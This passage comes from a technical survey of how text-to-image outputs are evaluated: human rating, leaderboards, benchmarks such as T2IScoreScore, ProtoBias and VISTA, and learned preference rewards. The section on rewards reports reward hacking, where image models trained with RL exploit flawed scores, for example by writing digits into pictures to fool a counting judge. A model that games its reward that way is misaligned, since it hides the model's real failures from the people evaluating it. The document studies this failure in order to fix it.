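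Common ways of combining ratings don't include these checks. *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) collects three more ratings when the first three differ by two points or more. *NegT2IBench* (2026) takes the majority of three answers, although all three agreed on only 70% of statements about what a picture should not contain. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful pictures with animal characters, has a third rater decide when the first two disagree. Raters rarely disagreed over explicit props such as a noose. Of the disputed pictures, 66% were labelled "hateful", the same label given to pictures that the first two raters agreed were hateful.

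These methods work well for counting apples, where a dissenting rater has probably made a mistake. For connotation, they remove part of what a researcher might want to measure. If six raters grade the plain room 5, 5, 5, 2, 2 and 2, the average is 3.5, the same as for a picture that half of them grade 3 and half grade 4. The first picture moves some people but not others, while everyone finds the second mediocre. A majority vote turns a two-to-one split over grief into a "yes". Filtering for agreement could drop the prompt altogether, so a score might do well on the remaining prompts without being tested on any picture that people read in different ways. Choosing expert panels or raters with special knowledge changes whose readings count, but these raters can disagree too.

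### Public comparison sites

Since 2023, public websites have collected far more judgements than any single study. Visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt by unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes several such sites, including LM Arena, which has millions of votes, and Alibaba's AI Arena, which requires at least 10,000 comparisons before it reports a model's rating. The sites turn votes into ratings with a formula like this one, where r is a model's rating:

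P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Leaderboards such as LM Arena usually publish their ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On September 4, 2026, Nano Banana 2 had 1,261 points on LM Arena and Nano Banana Pro had 1,232. The 29-point lead means voters should prefer Nano Banana 2's picture about 54% of the time.

Voters on LM Arena type their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, whereas AI Arena's operators select the prompts for voters. The operators left out prompts involving Chinese text because most competing models couldn't write it reliably, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). A voter who didn't write the funeral prompt can't know whose chair the writer meant, and can only compare the pictures with the words and their own idea of the scene.

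Even when voters know the intent, their choices also depend on what looks good. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used about 5 million LM Arena votes, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. They found that a model trained on such votes learns general preferences, especially for attractive pictures, but little about whether every requested object is present. Filtering out careless voters doesn't solve this, because a careful voter may prefer the prettier picture.

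Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tested one such preference, for attractive faces. They asked 47 people to rank faces described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the instructions mentioned "image fidelity/quality" rather than "aesthetic preference". In a simulated leaderboard, attractive generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 Elo points, or roughly two wins in three. The simulation deliberately paired faces that differed greatly in attractiveness, so the effect on a real leaderboard is probably smaller.

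Votes directly measure which pictures people prefer, so *K-Sort Eval* (2026) uses a public ranking as its standard for human preference. Votes measure text-image alignment less well, because one choice combines the match with everything else a voter likes. *Alchemist* (2025) separates the two by having three trained assessors compare each pair of pictures separately on relevance to the text, beauty, richness of detail and freedom from defects. An assessor could then prefer the cheerful dinner for its looks and still record that the dim room suits the evening after a funeral.

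## Whether scores rank a wrong image below a right one

A correlation with human ratings usually covers pictures from many prompts, and people tend to give lower ratings to pictures of prompts that are harder to draw. A score can therefore correlate with human ratings just by being lower for hard prompts, even if it doesn't rank a good picture of a prompt above a bad one. This is a real possibility for TIFA and DSG, because Ross and colleagues found that both scores fell on everyday captions as the number of questions rose, with rank correlations below −0.9.

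Controlled comparisons avoid this problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the picture. Researchers know which picture is worse, so they only have to check whether it scores lower. This can reveal faults that don't show up in an average. In *CROC*, for example, a question-based score called BVQA did worse than chance on spatial relations, which suggests that it tended to give higher scores to pictures with the relation reversed.

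### Chains of errors in T2IScoreScore

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, built T2IScoreScore, a benchmark with 165 prompts and about 2,800 pictures. Each prompt has between 4 and 76 pictures, grouped by their errors. One prompt describes a boy in a green shirt posing with some fruit. The first group of pictures has no errors, the second has no fruit, the third has a blue shirt, and the fourth has both errors. A score should fall at each step along two chains from the correct pictures to those with both errors, one through the missing fruit and one through the blue shirt. The benchmark never compares the pictures missing only the fruit with those where only the shirt is wrong, because people could reasonably disagree about which error is worse.

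The errors come from three sources. For designed errors, the researchers removed elements from a prompt, such as the teddy bear beside a Christmas tree, and generated pictures from the shortened versions. For photographs, they collected similar stock pictures and wrote a prompt that fitted only some of them. For naturally occurring errors, they generated many pictures from one prompt and recorded the image model's errors. Three people checked every set.

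A small invented example can illustrate the benchmark's two main measures. The prompt is "an empty chair at a table set for two", and each step has two pictures.

| Errors | Pictures | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two places laid, one chair empty | 0.74, 0.70 |
| 1 | One place laid, one chair empty | 0.72, 0.66 |
| 2 | One place laid, both chairs occupied | 0.60, 0.58 |

Ordering is Spearman's ρ between the scores and the number of errors, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Here it is 0.84, because one picture with an error scores higher than one without. Even a perfect order would give only 0.96, since the two pictures at each step have the same number of errors but different scores. This slightly disadvantages CLIPScore, because its scores rarely tie.

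Separation is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how little the scores of two neighbouring groups overlap. For every possible score, it compares the share of each group's pictures at or below that score, then takes the largest difference. In the example, it is 0.5 between the first two groups and 1 between the last two. It ignores direction, so it would also be 1 if every picture with an error scored higher than every picture without one.

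These are some of the results, multiplied by 100. The vision-language model that answered the questions is in brackets.

| Score | Ordering, designed errors | Ordering, photographs | Ordering, natural errors | Separation, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 90.3 |
| TIFA (InstructBLIP) | 80.2 | 65.1 | 71.6 | 80.5 |
| DSG (InstructBLIP) | 85.1 | 70.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
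| DSG (GPT-4V) | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 76.6 |
| VIEScore (LLaVA-1.5) | 42.5 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 50.7 |

The question-based scores were clearly better at ranking designed errors and photographs. On natural errors, the best one led CLIPScore by only 3.7 points, although DSG with GPT-4V needed roughly a million times as much computation. Designed errors probably suit these scores because removing the teddy bear from a prompt creates the fault that "is there a teddy bear?" checks for. Natural errors can be less clear-cut. The vision-language model also sometimes answered wrongly about things that weren't in the picture, so DSG gave the same score to two pictures that CLIPScore ranked correctly.

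CLIPScore's large lead in separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because small groups of random scores often differ by chance. With three pictures in each group, close to the benchmark's average of 3.4, random scores would reach an average separation of 57 out of 100. DSG gains less from this because it has only a few possible values, so many pictures tie. Even so, with Fuyu, the weakest vision-language model tested, DSG had an ordering score of only 14.2 on natural errors but a separation score of 50.3. The ordering results are therefore better evidence, and in those CLIPScore is close to the best question-based scores on natural errors.

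### Newer vision-language models

Saxon and colleagues expected better vision-language models to improve the question-based scores, but with diminishing returns. In their tests, replacing an older model, mPLUG, with GPT-4V raised TIFA's ordering score on natural errors from 68.2 to 69.5 and DSG's from 58.4 to 73.0. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a newer one raised VQAScore's group score on Winoground by almost 30 percentage points, but Saxon and colleagues didn't test VQAScore.

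On other data, DSG matched human judgments better than CLIPScore in one benchmark and worse in another. In *T2I-Eval-R1* (2025), the overall correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for DSG and 0.15 for CLIPScore. In *R2I-Bench* (2025), whose prompts require reasoning, college students compared pictures from two image models. CLIPScore matched their choices 63.1% of the time and DSG 52.0%. Neither benchmark uses chains of errors. The Winoground results suggest that a current VQAScore would order natural errors better than CLIPScore, but they don't measure this directly.

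### Changes that should not matter

A score can also change when the match between text and picture stays the same. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, raised every colour value below the maximum by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The change was invisible, but VQAScore moved by 0.44 points out of 100 on average and by as much as 10.36 for one picture. DSG moved by 3.09 points on average and by up to 50. DSG scores can jump this much because each prompt has only a few questions, and one changed answer can make several dependent questions count as "no".

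Averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces this noise, but the model with the higher average isn't necessarily more likely to produce the better picture for a single prompt. In one run, the image model PixArt-Sigma had an average VQAScore of 87.16 and Stable Diffusion XL had 86.01, a statistically significant difference. Yet PixArt-Sigma scored higher on only 49% of the prompts and Stable Diffusion XL on 50%, so PixArt-Sigma must have won by larger margins, on average, than it lost.

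*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested scores for captions of photographs, including CLIPScore and a judge based on GPT-5, and found changes that push the scores in a consistent direction. Turning a photograph upside down raised the scores by about 6–8%, although a caption such as "There is a bed" remained just as true. When two captioning systems differed by only 0.7% in average CLIPScore, moving the main object to another part of the picture reversed the order of their scores about 36% of the time. The GPT-5 judge showed the same tendencies but was less sensitive.

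Wording had a similar effect. For the same photographs, adding "African" to the caption lowered CLIPScore by about 7%, while adding "American" or "European" raised it by about 1%. In a check of 480 pairs of original and altered items, a majority of annotators found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of cases. The difference in scores suggests that CLIPScore depends partly on associations from CLIP's training, because a penalty for words that the picture can't confirm should lower the scores for "African bed" and "American bed" by about the same amount.

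### Typical but wrong pictures in ProtoBias

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether pictures that look typical get higher scores. Psychologists have found that people regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. The paper's benchmark, ProtoBias, pairs a correct picture of an untypical example with an incorrect picture of a typical one.

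A language model first wrote sets of three descriptions of a scene. In one set, the first description, a neutral prompt, describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The second replaces "animal" with "cockroach" and changes nothing else. The third replaces "animal" with "cat" and also changes a detail, such as the number of branches. Other language models then removed faulty sets, leaving 8,225.

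Three image models generated pictures from the second and third descriptions. Two vision-language models then scored each picture out of 10 against its own description, and the researchers kept a pair only if both pictures scored at least 8 with both models. This left 45,400 pairs in three domains: animals, objects (such as a bean bag and a chair) and people.

The score being tested sees only the neutral prompt. It should prefer the cockroach, because a cockroach is an animal and the branch is right. It fails if

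score(prompt, typical wrong picture) ≥ score(prompt, untypical right picture)

so a tie also counts as a failure. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly in a sample of 900. PickScore, like ImageReward, learned from people's choices, and ProtoScore is the researchers' own.

| | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91 | 86 | 82 |
| CLIPScore | 25 | 28 | 32 |
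| PickScore | 32 | 34 | 31 |
| ImageReward | 52 | 48 | 62 |
| VQAScore | 51 | 47 | 55 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56 | 51 | 54 |
| ProtoScore | 95 | 91 | 98 |

CLIPScore's results are good evidence that it tends to score typical pictures higher. If the branch had no effect on its scores and neither animal tended to score higher, it would have been right on about half the pairs, but it failed on 68% to 75% of them. Differences in picture quality are unlikely to be the cause, because the correct and incorrect pictures had almost identical averages on two automatic quality measures.

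VQAScore's results are harder to interpret. The branch and the choice of animal may not have affected its scores, or some of the errors may have lowered the scores while the cat raised them. Pairs of images showing the same animal with and without the error would help separate these explanations.

GPT-5's result probably overstates its difficulty with typical pictures. It graded one picture at a time on a four-point scale, so it could easily give both pictures the same grade, and every tie counted as an error. For example, a judge that tied on 30% of the pairs and got 80% of the others right would score 56%, the same as GPT-5 on animals. The human raters saw the pictures side by side, which makes a small difference easier to notice.

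### Testing the design of ProtoBias

All the pictures are synthetic, and models filtered them. To check the filter, one trained person graded 900 pictures and disagreed with the decision to keep or reject for 14% of them, so some faulty pairs must remain. This may help explain why the human majority didn't choose the intended picture in 9% to 18% of pairs.

The human results come from only six people, all with a research or master's-level background. Agreement between pairs of raters (weighted κ) ranged from 0.41 to 0.87. Six raters are enough to show that the task usually has a clear answer, but not how different groups of people judge what is typical.

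The prompts about people have a more basic problem. One asks for "an uneducated person" in a study room with exactly one closed book on the desk. For negative descriptions like this, the researchers treated a Christian, American or heterosexual person as atypical and showed that person in the correct picture. The wrong picture showed someone they treated as typical, from a disadvantaged group such as Muslims, Nigerians or LGBTQ+ people, and also changed a detail such as the number of books. For positive descriptions, they swapped the groups.

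This setup can reveal a harmful association, such as a score linking poverty with a nationality. But a picture can't show whether a person is uneducated, and clothing or symbols are only rough signs of religion, nationality or sexual orientation. The researchers chose in advance which group would appear in the correct picture, and the only clear error is the detail about the book. The results for animals and objects are therefore better evidence about text-image alignment.

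ProtoScore's high accuracy should be read with similar caution. Roy and colleagues trained it on 12,000 examples from the same benchmark, in which the untypical picture is always the correct one. The animal part uses only 20 untypical animals, so the same ones almost certainly appear in both training and test examples. A model could do well by learning to prefer those animals, such as cockroaches and penguins, without counting any branches. On objects, ProtoScore chose the intended picture 98% of the time, while the human majority chose it only 82% of the time, so ProtoScore follows the researchers' labels more closely than people do.

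Tests on other data suggest that ProtoScore learned more than this shortcut. Its group score on Winoground was 64.2%, compared with 46.0% for VQAScore, though its newer vision-language model may explain part of this gain. On TIFA's 160 prompts, it ranked 68.4% of pairs in the same order as people, slightly below VQAScore's 71.2%.

Roy and colleagues also point to ProtoScore's low agreement with people as a limitation, with a κ of only about 0.2 in each domain. But κ is a poor guide here, because both ProtoScore and the raters nearly always chose the intended picture. On animals, ProtoScore chose it 95% of the time and the raters 91%, so chance alone would produce about 87% agreement. A κ of 0.18 corresponds to agreement on roughly 89% of the pairs. This is high, but it gives little evidence that ProtoScore can identify the pairs on which people disagreed with the label.

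### Expected answers from vision-language models

Vision-language models tested on their own are also biased towards what is typical. *CounterCount* (2026) uses pairs of pictures in which a subject has either its usual number of some feature or a different number. Across 16 models, accuracy fell from 91.6% on the usual pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people remained close to perfect. Most of the wrong answers gave the usual number. On an ordinary picture, a model can answer correctly just from knowledge of the subject.

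*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found that the drop from original to altered pictures was largest on counting questions. Its default setup explicitly gives the model the normal expectation, which may strengthen the effect.

TIFA and similar scores can rate a wrong image as highly as a right one when the vision-language model answers a question incorrectly. Suppose the prompt asks for a dog with five legs, and one image model draws it correctly while another draws an ordinary dog. If the vision-language model answers "four" for both, the two pictures tie and the correct one gets no credit for its most important feature.

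A model can answer the questions correctly by guessing the expected answer instead of looking carefully at the picture. Ross and colleagues replaced the vision-language model in TIFA and DSG with a language model that received the questions but no picture, and the scores were only slightly lower. Many of the right answers were "yes" or the first option, so the model could often guess them. The original scores dropped sharply when the researchers substituted random pictures, so they did depend on the pictures to some extent. But a random picture usually shows something completely different, which is much easier to notice than a small error such as a fifth leg.

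### Unusual and ironic prompts

None of these studies tested irony, so applying their results to it is an inference. The risk depends partly on what the prompt says. The neutral prompt in ProtoBias never names the cockroach, and a score would probably do better if it did, since even CLIPScore can match the word "cockroach" with a picture of one. The preference for typical images should matter most when the writer intends an unusual feature that the prompt leaves out, or when the vision-language model has to detect a detail that conflicts with what it would predict.

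Irony combines both difficulties. Suppose someone types "perfect weather for a picnic" and wants a picture of a family under one umbrella, watching their sandwiches float away. A sunny meadow fits the words better and is a more typical picnic, so CLIPScore would probably rank it first. VQAScore might do the same, because it checks whether the picture shows "perfect weather for a picnic", and the flooded picnic literally does not. A program that generates several pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one could then discard the only picture the writer wanted.

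A judge model might do better with suitable instructions. In *CounterCount*, models relied more on the picture when the researchers warned them that the number might be unusual or let them reason before answering. Telling a judge that the picnic prompt is ironic could have a similar effect, but whoever writes that instruction must already know about the irony, which isn't stated in the prompt's five words.

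## Scores learned from people's choices and used in training

Several research groups have trained models to predict which of two pictures people will choose for a prompt. The best known are ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), all from 2023. Developers use these models' scores to compare image models and to train them. A score that is accurate enough for comparison can still make an image model worse when used as a training target.

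### How a model learns to predict choices

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, trained PickScore on the choices of people who made pictures with a web app. The other groups collected choices from different people and gave them different instructions:

| Score | Who chose | What they went by |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Crowd workers (136,892 examples) | Match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness |
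| HPS | Users of Stability AI's Discord channel (about 25,000 ratings) | Their own preference |
| PickScore | 4,375 users of the web app (583,747 examples) | Their own preference |
| HPSv2 and HPSv3 | Annotators who ranked several pictures | Personal taste, match with the text and image quality |

PickScore multiplies CLIP's similarity by a constant, and further training adjusts CLIP's two encoders so that chosen pictures score higher than rejected ones. If s(x, y) is the score of picture y for prompt x, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first of two pictures is

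P(y₁ chosen) = exp(s(x, y₁)) / [exp(s(x, y₁)) + exp(s(x, y₂))]

Public comparison sites use the same formula, with a rating for each image model in place of a score for each picture.

Suppose that, for the funeral prompt, the dim room scores 20.4 and the cheerful dinner 21.2. These scores are invented, but PickScores are often in the low twenties. The predicted probability that the user chooses the dim room is 1 / (1 + exp(0.8)), or 0.31. If the user does choose it, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17, and training raises the dim room's score relative to the dinner's. If the user chooses the dinner, the loss is 0.37. If the user declares a tie, the target probability is 0.5 for each picture.

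PickScore was 70.5% accurate at predicting app users' choices that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 66.7% for HPS, 61.1% for ImageReward and 60.8% for the original CLIP. Random guessing would get 56.8%, because ties earn half a point. PickScore had an advantage, since its training choices came from the same app. It also did slightly better than the researchers' friends and colleagues, who reached 68.0% but hadn't written the prompts.

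### Why the scores mix alignment with attractiveness

Like votes on comparison sites, these choices reflect how attractive the pictures are as well as how closely they match the prompt. When both pictures match equally well, the choice depends on things like colour, lighting and faces, and the scoring model learns to reward those. Such pairs have probably become more common as image models have improved. The scores also measure alignment, and in the comparison by Kasaei and colleagues they came first for three of the eight kinds of prompt. But Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive pictures than CLIP did, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

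Mannering and colleagues measured this effect for faces. They took 100 portraits, edited 40 attributes one at a time and scored all the results against the caption "a photo of a face". Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64) and HPSv3 (0.52). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. This may be because ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on personal taste, but ImageReward also differs from the other scores in its data and underlying model.

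### How a score becomes a training target

The simplest way to use a score is to generate many pictures and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts by varying the noise and adding phrases such as "award-winning". People preferred the picture with the highest PickScore to a single ordinary one in 71.4% of comparisons.

Reinforcement learning changes the image model itself. The model draws several pictures for a prompt, and a program scores each one. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely and the steps that led to low scores less likely. A score in this role is called a reward. GRPO, a common method, compares each picture with the others in its group:

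advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes similar pictures more likely in future.

Under this pressure, a score can stop tracking quality. Researchers checked it on pictures from ordinary models, but training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of picture that no one checked. There is also a limit to how well a picture can match its text. Once the table has two places and an empty chair, the match has little room to improve, but if brighter colours raise the score, training will keep making them brighter. *GARDO* (2025) formally defines this failure, known as reward hacking, as occurring when a model that maximizes the substitute reward does worse on the true objective than the original model did.

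### Cases in which the reward rose and the pictures got worse

In an early example, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called DDPO and used it to train Stable Diffusion with a reward from LLaVA, a vision-language model. LLaVA described each picture, and a program compared the description with the prompt. For prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures came to match the prompt much more closely. They also became more like cartoons, although the reward didn't specify a style. Drawings of such scenes may be more common than photographs in the training data, or LLaVA may recognize simple drawings more easily.

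Given prompts for a specific number of animals, the model learned to write something resembling that number in the picture. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA is easily misled by writing in a picture, so an approximate label earned the reward even when the number of turtles was wrong.

Learned preference scores have similar weaknesses. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with several rewards. They did not train with PickScore or ImageReward. They tested the resulting models on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts, each with a checklist that Gemini 2.5 Pro used to grade the images.

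| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

When HPSv2 was the reward, its score kept rising while the colours became oversaturated and the checklist results fell. PickScore and ImageReward still rose slightly. They also learned from people's choices, so they probably score strong colours somewhat higher too. Training with UnifiedReward, another learned reward, made the pictures unnaturally dark, but all three scores in the table rose and the fault was visible only in the pictures.

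In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro with HPS and with two rewards for alignment, an object detector and a judge model that checks whether the picture matches the prompt. Each alignment reward raised its own score but lowered scores for preference and beauty, and the pictures became simple scenes centred on one or a few objects. HPS made the pictures more vivid but less accurate. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, HPS training raised the larger Janus-Pro's average mark for beauty from 0.553 to 0.653, but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. The smaller version, which started with much lower marks, improved on all three, so training on a flawed reward can still help a weak model.

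The pictures also still had distorted objects and duplicated limbs, whichever reward was used. The researchers therefore collected 202 pairs of pictures for the same prompts, with visible defects in only one picture of each pair. HPS gave the picture without visible defects the higher score in 53% of pairs, and ImageReward did so in 68%, counting ties as half. Training with a reward that barely penalizes such defects does little to teach the image model to avoid them.

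### Visual habits from a judge model

A judge model can also pass on its tendencies through written corrections. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li and colleagues had a judge rewrite the prompt whenever a picture failed, then trained the image model to produce from the original prompt the image it would have produced from the rewritten one. The sunsets described earlier came from a judge instructed to favour them, but even an ordinary judge expanded prompts of about 10 words to between 22 and 25 and added unrequested scenery or lighting in 59% to 74% of its revisions.

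These additions can outweigh the correction. When the researchers told the judge to favour the look of vintage film, 99.9% of the pictures had that look after training with an existing method, and the model's GenEval 2 score (GM) fell from 19.6 to 11.4. Their own method has the judge write a description with a gap in it. The program fills the gap once with the correct detail, such as "four" monkeys, and once with the error in the picture, such as "three". Training uses only the difference between the two versions, so any scenery they share cancels out. With the same judge and the same instruction, the GenEval 2 score rose to 31.2, and only 2.9% of the pictures looked vintage.

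The method still changed style somewhat. With the ordinary judge, the share of pictures with plain backgrounds rose from 62.2% before training to 76.2% after. None of the prompts specified this change, though it is probably less of a problem than unwanted sunsets.

### How well the remedies work

Combining rewards helps when their errors differ. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, adding CLIP to HPSv2 brought the checklist score back to slightly above its starting point, but some oversaturation remained. Hong and colleagues found that combining HPS with a detector made training more stable but didn't remove the vivid colours or the distorted objects.

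Pairwise comparisons gave the best results in the table above. Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on the way GRPO scales rewards. If four pictures have rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, the standard deviation is about 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages, so a difference that may be pure noise affects training as much as a large one. They propose having a judge compare every pair of pictures in the group and using each picture's win rate, the share of the others it beats, as its reward.

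The scaling explanation seems incomplete. If the pairwise judge ranks the four pictures in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and GRPO turns these into the same advantages as before. The improvement must then come from a better ordering, which is plausible because small differences are easier to judge side by side. The pairwise judge was also a different model from the ones that gave single scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pairwise format.

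Testing with a judge not used in training is useful only if its faults differ from those of the training judge. UniGenBench revealed the damage from HPSv2 but not the dark style that UnifiedReward produced. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, Li and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on one judge's labels inherits that judge's biases. They trained their own judge on reviews by 80 annotators from art academies and recommend it as a training signal. Its rankings correlate at 0.92 with experts' rankings, but agreement on existing pictures doesn't show whether its scores would stay reliable if a model trained against it for thousands of steps.

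A new reward can also target a known fault. For ArtifactReward, Hong and colleagues asked a vision-language model about visible defects, using about 200 example pictures to refine the question. ArtifactReward chose the picture without visible defects in 80% of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS training for the larger Janus-Pro raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered beauty from 0.653 to 0.582. Consistency with the prompt rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below its level before training.

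Mannering and colleagues corrected the preference score itself by adding a term that depends on how attractive the face is. This reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Both remedies require researchers to discover the fault first.

More general precautions limit how far training goes. Developers can stop training early, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) notes that while this can prevent a collapse, it doesn't remove the causes. They can also penalize a model for moving away from its original version. According to *GARDO*, this slows learning because the original usually isn't very good at the task.

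### Plain, ugly and bleak prompts

The conflict between attractiveness and alignment is greatest when the prompt asks for something unattractive. Mannering and colleagues generated pictures for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise their HPSv2.1 score. With the image model PixArt-α, the score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, but the faces became attractive, the opposite of what the prompt asked for. A separate model's estimate of their attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

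In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of such requests. They rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that people usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blur or negative emotion. They generated a picture from each version of a caption, then checked which of the two scored higher for the rewritten version. A vision-language model that agreed closely with human raters (κ = 0.80) supplied the right answers. CLIP was right 91% of the time, PickScore 85%, ImageReward 76%, HPSv2.1 57% and HPSv3 38%. HPSv3 therefore usually scored the conventional picture higher than the one that fitted the request. The large differences between the scores suggest that learning from choices doesn't have to produce this failure.

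The results were similar for emotions. The researchers generated pictures of happy people and edited them to show sadness, fear or anger, changing as little else as possible. When the prompt specified the negative emotion, HPSv3 chose the right picture 44% of the time for sadness, 32% for fear and 19% for anger. ImageReward did better, at 77%, 49% and 55%.

Image models trained on such scores can lose the ability to draw these emotions. Guo and colleagues gave 30 neutral prompts, each with one word for the emotion, to several versions of Flux, and another model rated how clearly each face showed that emotion. The versions included DanceFlux, which was trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP, and PrefFlux, which was trained with Wang and colleagues' pairwise method.

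| Version | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| PrefFlux | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Including CLIP in the reward didn't preserve negative emotions in DanceFlux's images. PrefFlux's images retained them, which is some evidence that the result depends on the reward and that reinforcement learning doesn't always make faces more cheerful.

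The choice of training data may contribute to HPSv3's results. According to Guo and colleagues, its annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and training used only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. These rules remove differences in taste as well as careless answers.

None of these experiments used a scene like the funeral prompt's, where a room and an empty chair convey the sadness. If the same preferences apply to rooms, a model trained on HPSv3 would probably add warm light and richer colours to the dim room.

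## Figures of speech drawn as objects in the VISTA benchmark

An image model can also miss the meaning of a prompt by drawing a figure of speech as a real object. The sentence "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up" mentions a dragon only to convey the island's shape. The island is the tenor, the thing described, and the dragon is the vehicle, the thing it is compared to. A picture of the island with a real dragon on the beach contains everything the sentence names but shows a scene the sentence doesn't describe.

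Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) call this error figurative vehicle intrusion in *Presence Is Not Faithfulness*. Question-based scores can reward it. TIFA turns the elements of a prompt into questions, which might include "is there a dragon?" with "yes" as the expected answer. The picture with the dragon on the beach then gets a point that a more faithful picture could lose.

The paper also formally defines an intrusion as a picture recognizably showing a concept that the prompt mentions but that should not exist as a separate object in the intended scene. This definition is hard to apply when the prompt compares shapes. A faithful picture gives the island something like a dragon's outline, and viewers might well recognize a dragon in it. The judge model is told not to count mood, colour, lighting or composition as the object itself, but its instructions don't mention shape.

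### The prompts and the V-Score

In September 2026, Ma and colleagues published VISTA, a benchmark for measuring how often image models make this error. It has 1,930 figurative prompts: 440 in Chinese, 490 in English, 500 in Japanese and 500 in Arabic. The prompts come from books, websites, existing datasets, human writers and language models. About a third are similes. The others are metaphors, idioms and phrases in which the vehicle stands in for the tenor. The researchers kept only prompts that have an identifiable tenor and vehicle and don't require the vehicle to appear in the image.

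A language model wrote four multiple-choice questions for each prompt, and human annotators checked and revised them. Each question has four options, worth 3, 2, 1 or 0 points. The questions cover:

- whether the tenor is still the subject of the picture (T)
- whether the picture avoids showing the vehicle as an object (A)
- whether the scene is coherent (S)
- whether the picture conveys the figurative meaning (M)

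A judge model answers the questions from the picture. With each mark divided by 3, the score of a picture is

V-Score = 100 × (0.3 × T + 0.3 × A + 0.2 × S + 0.2 × M)

An image model's V-Score is the average over all its pictures. These are invented marks for three pictures of the island:

| Picture | T | A | S | M | V-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island with a ridge that suggests a dragon | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
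| Ordinary flat island | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 80 |
| Island with a dragon standing on the beach | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 70 |

The third picture loses only the 30 points for the vehicle. This seems lenient, since it has exactly the error that VISTA is about. Someone illustrating a novel couldn't use it, because readers would think the story has a dragon in it. A stricter rule, such as taking the lowest mark as VIEScore does, would give it 0, but would also give 0 to the ordinary island, which an illustrator might accept.

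### Results for five image models

To limit costs, the researchers tested 193 prompts, a representative tenth of the total. Five image models each generated one picture per prompt (DALL·E 2 and 3 generated only 192 each), and GPT-5.5 judged them. The last two columns of the table come from a smaller comparison with TIFA-like questions.

| Image model | V-Score, 193 prompts | Full marks for avoiding the vehicle | No marks for avoiding the vehicle | TIFA-like score, 40 prompts | V-Score, same 40 prompts |
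|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 79.31 | 35.8% | 17.6% | 92.0 | 78.50 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 79.12 | 31.6% | 15.5% | 93.5 | 77.17 |
| DALL·E 3 | 78.89 | 35.4% | 20.3% | 94.5 | 76.50 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 78.86 | 33.2% | 20.7% | 98.5 | 76.25 |
| DALL·E 2 | 77.38 | 32.3% | 23.4% | 94.5 | 73.83 |

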